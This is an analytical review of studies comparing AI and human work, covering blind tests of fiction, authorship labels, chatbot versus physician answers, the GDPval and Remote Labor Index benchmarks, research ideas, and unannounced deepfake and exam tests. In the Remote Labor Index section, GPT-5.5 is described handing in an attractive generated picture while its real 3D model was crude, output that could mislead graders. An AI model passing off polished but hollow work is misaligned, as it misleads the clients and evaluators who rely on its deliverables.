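*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used many more texts and two kinds of reader. The study asked people and AI systems to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, and gave both the same detailed instructions about the content. The human writers had trained in leading American master's programmes in creative writing.

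The AI excerpts came in two versions. For the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and some examples. For the second, which covered 30 of the authors, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

The judges were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific. In each comparison, they read one human and one AI excerpt, both unlabelled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI excerpt.

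| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports these differences as odds ratios, which makes them look larger. When trained writers compared human and prompted AI excerpts on quality, the odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper presents as a roughly eightfold preference for the human excerpts. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. When judges must pick one of two, each of those odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so judges chose about 36 AI excerpts for every 100 human ones,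 or the AI excerpt in 27% of comparisons. The same conversion reproduces the win rates that the paper gives for the fine-tuned model.

With prompted AI, the two groups of readers disagreed about whether the AI or the humans wrote better. Neither result is more correct than the other. The general readers are a better guide to what book buyers might like, and the trained writers to what an editor or a prize jury might think. The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well, while the general readers agreed barely more than they would by chance. The 57% therefore reflects a slight lean toward the AI excerpts among people with very different tastes.

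Differences between readers may also explain other conflicting results. *The Reader is the Metric* starts from that hypothesis and reanalyses five datasets with 1,471 stories and judgements from 101 critics, students and general readers. But studies also differ in their models, prompts and stories, so two studies can disagree for reasons other than their readers' taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem because both of their groups judged excerpts from the same experiment.

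The evidence for the fine-tuned model is strong on this task. General readers and trained writers both favoured it, and it beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky imitations can't explain the result. The trained writers' preference on quality was modest, though, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%.

The fine-tuned model beat skilled writers who were imitating someone else. The study did not compare ChatGPT with Atwood or Han, or test the trained writers' work in their own voices. The fine-tuned model's win also does not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works and generating the text cost a median of only $81 per author, but someone still has to collect those works.

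Fine-tuning also made the text harder to recognise as AI-generated. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained writers, the prompted excerpts with the most machine-like Pangram scores were also the least popular. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of this to clichés, which fine-tuning reduced. The trained writers may have disliked the clichés themselves, or may have taken them as signs of AI and marked the excerpts down for that. Pangram's scores can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't measure which excerpts the readers suspected.

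### Excerpts and whole works

Critics object that these tests use paragraphs rather than whole books. According to FlowingData, the passages in the Times quiz did not require sustained coherence, and longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. In *A simple question about AI and art*, Mauk questions what it means for one "orphaned paragraph" to be better than another.

Short excerpts also make the comparison unequal. Sagan wrote his sentences for a chapter that explains and supports them, whereas Claude wrote its passage to stand alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post made this complaint about the Sagan passage, which lost by the widest margin.

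Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word limit by arguing that an excerpt isolates the voice, style and quality that a longer work has to sustain, and that people already build books out of shorter pieces of AI text. This is a fair reason to test excerpts first. But a 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long, and a writer who does well at each piece can still fail at plot or repeat the same effects. The researchers also compare the cost of AI text with what trained writers would charge for a whole novel, and acknowledge that their figure for AI leaves out the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

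Testing complete but very short works answers part of the objection. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked readers to rate them and guess their origin. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers could not reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories. But 350 words still leave little room for a plot to go wrong, and the readers had again chosen to take part.

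For whole books, the available evidence points the other way. Holloway describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, prices and promotion, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the writing.

A direct test would take complete human and AI stories and randomly assign each reader to see the first 60 words, the first 450 words or the whole story. If readers who saw more text chose the AI stories less often, the critics would be right that excerpts favour AI.

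Short side-by-side comparisons may also suit chatbots because of how developers train them. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read points out that developers have people choose the better of two replies, then train the model to produce the kind of reply that people choose. A test in the same format measures something the model was trained to do, and its result may not predict what keeps someone reading for a week.

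### Guesses about the author in a blind test

Even when researchers withhold the author's name, readers will guess whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. Read argues that blind preference tests are therefore often tests of detection. On this account, readers first decide from the style which passage a person wrote, then prefer it because they want to prefer human writing. Readers who mistook an AI's smooth prose for a person's would therefore choose the AI passage. Porter and Machery explain their poetry results in the reverse order, with readers first enjoying a poem and then believing that a person wrote it.

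Chen and colleagues examined this link using responses to the AI Art Turing Test, an online challenge with 50 selected pictures. Of the 11,123 participants, 9,152 named a favourite picture and also judged whether a person or AI made it. They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The researchers estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how readily each participant said "human" and how human each picture looked to participants overall.

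The link appeared for all 50 pictures and was about equally strong for AI and human favourites. It was also about equally strong among people who said they looked for errors such as malformed hands and people who said they judged good art to be human.

Of the participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still had an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Among participants whose favourite was AI-made, 80% of the low-opinion group believed that a person had made it, compared with 56% of the high-opinion group.

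Chen and colleagues reanalysed data from the 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment who rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. These participants rated each poem before guessing its source. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. This increase was the same for human and AI poems, although participants rated the AI poems higher overall (5.30 compared with 4.18).

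These figures also allow a rough test of Read's argument. Other participants in the experiment learned, truthfully or not, that either a named poet or an AI program had written the poems, and those who thought it was a poet gave ratings 0.81 points higher. In the blind group, readers called AI poems human 61% of the time and human poems 55% of the time. If a guess affects ratings as much as a label does, that six-point gap would raise the AI poems' average by about

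0.06 × 0.81 ≈ 0.05 points

The AI poems' actual lead was 1.12 points, so mistaken beliefs about authorship can explain very little of it in this experiment, even though each reader's beliefs and ratings were closely linked. Such beliefs could matter much more in a test where most readers took the AI items for human and the human items for AI.

People can also tell the sources apart without preferring either. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed who wrote each one and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and they showed no overall preference for human or AI justifications.

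### Four explanations and an experiment to separate them

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why people might like a work and believe that a person made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they already believe a human made it, as Read suggests. This would explain why the link between belief and enjoyment was strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, at 24.8 points, and weakest among those with the highest, at 16.6. The effect of labels on the poetry ratings shows that beliefs can change enjoyment. In the art test, people also named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from those they already thought were human.

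Alternatively, people may treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker because they think only a human mind can make moving art. Some participants gave this kind of reason in their own words. It would also explain why the link remained among people who admire AI art, though admirers may still value human authorship. Readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them, but they could have suspected AI from the first line, so the order of the questions doesn't show which judgment came first.

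Something in the work could also make viewers both like it and think a person made it. For example, a viewer who recognises a famous painting may love it and know that a person made it. Recognition can't be the main explanation here, since the link was just as strong among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. A more general impression, such as a sense that the maker intended every detail, could still explain the link, because AI pictures can give that impression too.

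Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues that randomised whether people rated the images before or after judging their source. The order made no difference, as we would expect if people wanted to be consistent, but the other explanations could produce the same result.

To separate the first two explanations, researchers have to change people's enjoyment without changing the work. They could, for example, play pleasant music to a random half of the viewers. If people use enjoyment as evidence, the music should make them more likely to think a person made the picture. The researchers would then remind some of these viewers that the music might be affecting their mood. Earlier research on mood found that people stop treating a feeling as information once they notice its real cause, so the reminder should weaken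 the link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it. If belief comes first, the reminder should change little.

The reminder could also distract viewers or change how they look at the picture, so Chen and colleagues call for a control group that receives a comparable intervention. They also recommend measuring beliefs about the source on a continuous scale. A second part of the experiment could randomise labels to measure how much belief changes enjoyment of the same pictures.

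### True and false labels

If all labels are truthful, every item labelled as AI work is also AI work, so a study can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Researchers therefore use false labels for at least some participants. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave all readers human-written stories, but told some that an AI system had written them and others that a person had. Any difference between the two groups had to come from the label or from chance.

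The largest such project consisted of 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In the first five, participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the text. PsyPost reports that the researchers varied the point of view, emotional tone and form, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals or robots. Readers gave lower ratings when they thought AI had written the text, and none of these changes consistently reduced this effect. According to University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), readers also found identical text less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI was involved.

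This is good evidence that the penalty is widespread in ratings of creative writing, because it covers so many people and such varied material. The penalty may not extend to behaviour, since Abel and Johnson found that a label that lowered ratings of a story barely changed what readers would give up to finish it.

The penalty also depends on the kind of text. *Man vs. machine* used a similar crossed design for blog posts about research, where readers may care more about the findings than about the author. Readers were less inclined to engage with AI-written posts than with human-written ones under either label. They were slightly more inclined to engage with AI-written posts correctly labelled as AI than with those falsely labelled as human.

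Labelling who wrote each piece can change the result of a comparison. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, participants shared a personal story and then read others. Without labels, they felt more empathy for stories that ChatGPT had based on their own story than for existing human stories, by 0.34 points. With labels, the difference shrank to 0.09 points and was no longer significant. When the ChatGPT stories were not based on the participant's own, participants felt more empathy for the human stories, by 0.18 points without labels and 0.49 with them. Labels therefore favoured the human stories by about 0.3 points in both cases. Tailoring the ChatGPT story to the participant made a larger difference, about half a point, so ChatGPT's advantage without labels supports a claim about personalised stories, not AI stories in general.

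### Whether authorship should count

Supporters of blind tests argue that if a reader enjoys a story and then marks it down on learning that AI wrote it, the story has not become worse, because the words are the same. Il Foglio calls the idea that a biography or hard work makes a story worth more "an aesthetic prejudice". On this view, blind ratings measure quality, and the gap between blind and labelled ratings measures bias.

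The opposing argument is that a work of art is partly something a person did. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people valued the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker with experiences of their own. Someone can prize a letter because a friend wrote it, without misjudging its prose. A blind test removes this part of the value, so it can't show that readers would be equally content with AI work.

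Knowing the author can also change how a reader understands the words. The Times described McCarthy's line "As well ask men what they think of stone" as clunky. Persico-Shammas (2026), in *LLM Creative Writing*, replies that McCarthy left out a word deliberately, because that is how the character speaks. Readers who know McCarthy's novels will look for a purpose in the missing word, but may see only an error if the paragraph is unsigned. Blind tests can therefore cause readers to miss some of a text's quality, particularly when the writing is difficult.

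Much of the disagreement over blind and labelled tests is about which claim the test should support. A blind test comes close to measuring what matters for an advertisement or a product description, because few readers care who wrote it, but a labelled test is more relevant for a memoir or a love poem, where authorship is part of what the reader wants.

Readers may rate a text lower under an AI label because they expect AI writing to be poor and read it less generously, which would be a mistake if the text is good. Or they may judge the text fairly and still value it less because no person wrote it. Researchers can reduce the first effect by revealing the author only after readers have finished and rated the work. Chen and colleagues cite a study that did this with images, and people still evaluated an image less favorably after learning that AI had made it. The label came too late to affect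 the first viewing, so at least some of the penalty must come from what people think when they learn who made the image.

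## Expert comparisons of professional work

A contract or a diagnosis can fail to serve its purpose in ways that someone without training may not notice, so researchers who compare AI and human work in the professions often ask specialists to judge it. However, the specialists usually see the work before anyone has relied on it.

### Chatbots and physicians

The best-known early example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered for strangers on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of unlabelled answers. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements, and rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

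The physicians' answers set a low standard. Volunteers had written them for strangers, and the answers averaged only 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's, so they had little room for explanation or sympathy. The result supports the claim that ChatGPT wrote fuller and kinder answers than unpaid physicians on a forum. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would do better than a patient's own doctor. Because the graders were clinicians, it also doesn't show how patients would react.

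Later studies fixed some of these faults. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* used a large sample of online participants instead of clinicians, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. Participants found answers more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, and they gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

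In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten exchanges from patients' electronic health records rather than a forum, and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider had. Members of the public identified the source correctly about 65% of the time, for both chatbot and human answers. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions from five specialties on a German website where specialists reply to patients. The researchers told ChatGPT to write as a physician and deleted phrases that gave it away, such as "I am an online chatbot".

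The result can reverse with a different set of questions and physicians. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at giving advice about medicines, although their median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186, so longer answers do not always do better. Some researchers still use forum replies as the human standard. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as written by physicians. Assessors rated the Reddit replies worse in nine of ten areas, but that result depends as much on the forum as on the models.

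### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison that uses work from experienced professionals as the standard. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including real estate broker and film editor. The occupations are mainly digital and among the highest-earning in the nine largest sectors of the US economy.

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The published scores come from a set of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which took professionals an average of about seven hours each.

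Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human work, giving nine comparisons per model on each task. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task. The main scores include every attempt, not just the best.

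The headline figure is usually the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the highest share as of February 2026 was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The table gives the results for that model and for the standard GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, along with a score that counts each tie as half a win.

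| Model | Won | Tied | Lost | Won or tied | Ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |

The two models are three points apart if ties count in full and ten points apart if only wins count. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties in full because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human work. This is sensible, but a win-or-tie rate of 50% then no longer means equal performance. Two equally good professionals who tied in 14% of comparisons would each win 43%, giving each a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that level. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so it was further behind the professionals than a comparison with 50% would imply.

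Individual verdicts are also noisy. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 work that had lost, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. Averaging over 220 tasks removes much of this noise from the overall score, but each occupation's win rate depends on just five tasks.

Models have improved a lot since February 2026, and many newer scores come from a variant of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. The scores use Elo, a chess rating system in which a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. According to Brand and Burnham's February description of the variant, an AI judge compares models' work only with other models' work, not with a professional's. The scores can therefore rank models but can't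 be converted into a win rate against human experts.

### When graders recognise the AI's work

OpenAI removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have worked out which deliverables were AI-made. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

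Blinding can fail almost completely. In the study of advice about medicines, one evaluator recognised 69 of the 70 chatbot answers and the other two recognised all 70. Professionals who use chatbots at work may be especially good at recognising AI writing, as the freelancers were in Russell and colleagues' study of AI articles.

As in blind tests of creative work, graders' guesses about whether a person or an AI produced the work can affect their choices. Some may distrust AI work and search harder for mistakes, while others may favour it, so the win rate alone doesn't show which way the bias goes.

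Researchers can measure the failure by asking graders, after each choice, which deliverable they think AI produced. If p is the share of correct guesses, 2p − 1 is a simple index that is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. It also helps to estimate the damage. Suppose graders choose a deliverable 10 percentage points less often when they believe that AI made it. Correct guesses lower the AI system's win rate by 10 points, and wrong ones raise it by 10, because the grader then penalises the human work. The overall change is

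−(2p − 1) × 10 points

If graders guess correctly 80% of the time, the win rate is 6 points too low, but if they guess at random, the errors cancel out.

The guesses need careful interpretation because people tend to attribute work they like to humans, as they did in the poetry and art tests. A separate group of experts who only try to identify the AI work would give a less biased estimate of p. The size of the penalty, 10 points in this example, has to come from an experiment that randomly assigns labels, as in the crossed designs with short stories.

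Rewriting all the work in one style would hide whether a person or an AI produced it, but in GDPval it would also remove differences in quality that the study should measure. Claude Opus 4.1 did well partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, which matter to a client.

### Whether a client would accept the work

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses a threshold instead of a preference judgment. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had already completed, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

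In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI system's work on each project with a freelancer's and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals, based on their work | Completed freelance projects |
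| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge's question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this one? |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting for GDPval, but that can hardly explain a gap of nearly 70 points. The treatment of ties can't explain it either, because both scores give an AI system credit for matching the human work.

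Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Brand and Burnham point to the longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. The second reason looks stronger. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that on the RLI, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Early RLI tests also gave models only an hour per project and little suitable software.

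The acceptance threshold matters too, because a client may reject a whole project over one bad part. If a project has ten parts and all must be right, a system that gets each part right 70% of the time, independently, will complete about 3% of projects (0.7¹⁰). At 90% per part, it will complete about 35%. A system can therefore improve for a long time with little change in its automation rate, then seem to improve suddenly. The early results fit this pattern, as newer models were already winning more often in comparisons between AI systems when the best automation rate was 2.5%.

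Since then, the top rate has risen to 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it reached 41.3% in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on GDPval-AA, scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, so chance in the choice of projects doesn't explain its lead over the other two.

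Some of the rise since the launch comes from changes to the test setup rather than better models. For the tests of Fable 5, the organisers allowed up to 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. They also raised the budget from $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. These changes are suitable for testing what a well-equipped system can do, but they make the early and late scores hard to compare.

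Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence that they agreed about which projects should pass, because the best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. Separate agreement figures for accepted and rejected projects would be more useful, especially now that the top system passes two in five.

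Judging whether work is acceptable also takes more than a look at the result. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture could have preferred it to honest work. The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This gives some support to rankings such as GDPval-AA, but not to treating an AI judge's pass rate as a human one.

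Neither benchmark covers the conversations in which clients explain and change what they want. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length and left the model to work out the missing context. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is a reason not to read 41% as the share of a freelancer's job that AI can do.

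### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Even a careful client can accept work that later turns out badly. Si and colleagues tested how much this matters for research proposals by having experts judge the same ideas before and after someone carried them out.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal, and others reviewed proposals. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in a single style.

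Reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 to 5.13), but that difference was not significant. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since most of the researchers came up with theirs for the study.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either humans or AI and wrote up the results as short papers. Experts then reviewed the papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the original proposals and the finished papers.

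| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. For effectiveness, the AI ideas first led by 6.00 to 4.83, then trailed by 4.13 to 4.78. The study shows that the reviewers' first impressions had favoured the AI ideas too much, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better, because the later difference was not significant.

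Chance may account for part of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out began 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness, compared with 0.34 points in the first study. If generous reviews produced the extra 0.83 points, regression to the mean would have removed them even without an experiment, but that is less than half of the 1.83-point swing between the two sources.

The main explanation is that the two sets of reviewers had different evidence. Reviewers of the finished paper can see the results, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and a fluent, detailed plan can make success easy to imagine. The finished papers also gave reviewers more to criticise, which helps explain why the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. The researchers concluded that any changes people made to the ideas while carrying them out did not explain the gap.

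The same problem affects other professional work to different degrees. A specialist can check most of a translation by reading it, but can't tell from reading a pricing plan whether customers will pay. For work like the pricing plan, a win rate measures how good the work looks to an expert. To make claims about its results, researchers need to follow up after someone has used it.

### Serious errors behind equal win rates

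A win rate counts both a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as one loss. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses on GDPval were. They most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human version. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Catastrophic work was harmful or dangerously wrong, for example giving a wrong diagnosis or advising someone to commit fraud.

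GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons in the paper, so it lost at most 61%. Catastrophic losses therefore made up no more than about 1.8% of its results. The true rate of dangerous work may be higher, because the experts did not recheck the deliverables that won, and a polished report with a hidden error can win. Patwardhan and colleagues also give no comparable figure for the professionals, who make serious mistakes too.

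Two AI systems with the same win rate can differ greatly in the total cost of their errors. In a hypothetical example, each system does 1,000 tasks and wins or ties 700 of them. An ordinary loss costs $100 to fix, and a serious error costs $50,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties | 700 | 700 |
| Ordinary losses | 299 | 290 |
| Serious errors | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of ordinary losses | $29,900 | $29,000 |
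| Cost of serious errors | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Average cost per task | $80 | $529 |

Both systems have a win-or-tie rate of 70%, but system B's errors cost more than six times as much as system A's. On GDPval, a professional's time cost an average of $361 per task. If professionals made one serious error in 1,000 tasks, their total cost would be $411 per task, including errors, so replacing them would save money with system A but lose money with system B. OpenAI's estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as the paper acknowledges.

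A test large enough to measure a win rate may be too small to distinguish two systems by how often they make serious errors. If system A makes a serious error on 1 in 1,000 tasks and system B on 1 in 100, then over 220 tasks A has an 80% chance of making none and B has an 11% chance (0.99²²⁰). When a test finds no serious errors, a rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the number of tasks, which is about 1.4% for 220 tasks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a serious error.

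Researchers can learn more from the same budget by choosing tasks in which a serious error is possible, such as prescriptions with a dangerous drug interaction, and then adjusting the results for how common such tasks are in practice. Graders should check every deliverable for serious errors, including the winners and those made by humans, and keep this check separate from choosing which deliverable they prefer.

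## Unannounced tests and field studies

Experts who compare AI and human work for a study know they are in one, and many can guess that some of the work is AI-made. A lecturer marking exams or an employee reading email usually isn't thinking about that possibility. In an unannounced test, participants do another task, such as grading, without knowing that some items may be AI-made. Researchers can then measure whether participants become suspicious at all, or ignore suspicion and measure what they do. In a real setting, researchers also lose control of the base rate (the share of items that are AI-made), because they can add AI items but seldom know how many were already there.

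### Viewers without a warning

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, recruited 1,093 UK adults to watch five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five authentic clips. Another saw four of those clips and a deepfake by a visual effects artist. Neither group received a warning, and the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had not.

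About a third of people find something odd in a set of ordinary clips, so the similar share in the deepfake group doesn't show that a third of viewers noticed the deepfake. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −8 to +6 percentage points, so a few viewers in a hundred may still have noticed. People in the deepfake group who reported something odd chose one of the authentic clips most often and the deepfake second most often.

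The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake and asked which. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else. This score can't be compared directly with a one-in-five guess, because 45% of the group chose more than one video, which counted as wrong even if they included the deepfake. Among those who chose a single video, 39% picked the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. If these people had all guessed, the whole group's score would have been about 11%.

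The warned viewers therefore had some ability to spot this deepfake. The study's design can't establish Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that warnings do not enable people to find the faults by looking more closely. The 32.9% and the 21.6% come from different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the warning. Asking every group at the end which clips, if any, were deepfakes would have made the groups comparable.

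Knowing about deepfakes made people more suspicious but not clearly more accurate. Among unwarned viewers, those who had already heard of the technology were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the presence of a deepfake did not significantly affect their answers. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had a lower criterion rather than higher sensitivity. All of these results depend on one unusually polished deepfake.

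### Suspicion in people's own words

Groh and colleagues ran an experiment with 16 real and 16 fabricated political speeches without mentioning authenticity to the participants. They told 200 participants that they would see the kind of material "one might expect to see on social or digital media". After each of ten speeches, participants wrote down what came to mind. Three of the researchers then read every response and decided by majority whether it expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated.

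| Format | Suspicion of fabricated speeches | Suspicion of real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% |
| Audio only | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |

In another of their experiments, different participants had to say whether videos of the same speeches were real. They recognised 72% of the fabricated videos and mistook 14% of the real ones for fakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0.25. If a written suspicion counts as a verdict of "fake", the unprompted group had a d′ of about 1.1 and a much higher criterion of 1.0. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate would have fallen from 72% to about 43%. Most of the drop to 32% therefore probably reflects reluctance to raise the issue rather than a failure to see the difference.

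Even this group was somewhat prepared. As an attention check, everyone also watched an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. Half saw it before the speeches, which raised suspicion of real speeches by about 6 points and of fabricated ones by about 7, though the second increase narrowly missed significance. Viewers with no warning would therefore probably have voiced less suspicion of both. The interface also made people spend at least 30 seconds on each speech, longer than many would in a news feed.

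Deciding what counts as suspicion is also difficult. Two of the researchers found it in 11% of responses and the third in 22%. They agreed well about comments on videos but much less about comments on transcripts, where someone who doubts a statement may think either that the politician is lying or that the quotation is invented.

Researchers can also wait until people have finished with the material before asking about authenticity. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment by Lovato and colleagues in which viewers first rated how likeable the people in some videos were, then judged whether those people were real, and were right 51% of the time. Ramos lists a study by Kober and colleagues (2026) of text conversations with either an AI system or a human experimenter. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those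 who did not.

The 33-point gap is large, but the sample was only 21 women. Even if each condition had included 21 people, the intervals would run from about 65% to 95% and from 32% to 71%. A warning can also change the evidence a conversation provides, because someone who suspects a chatbot can ask questions to expose it, as in announced conversation tests. A person who becomes curious only afterwards has to rely on their memory of an ordinary chat.

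### AI answers in a real exam

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, ran an unannounced test in real university exams. In summer 2023, they entered 63 AI-written submissions in online psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. They generated the AI answers with GPT-4 from a standard prompt and used every one, changing them only by removing reference lists and lightly formatting essays.

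Markers flagged four of the 63 (6%, 95% interval about 2.5% to 15%) for poor academic practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. The markers did not know that the study was under way, but ChatGPT was a common topic among staff, and the university's guidance to markers was to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true.

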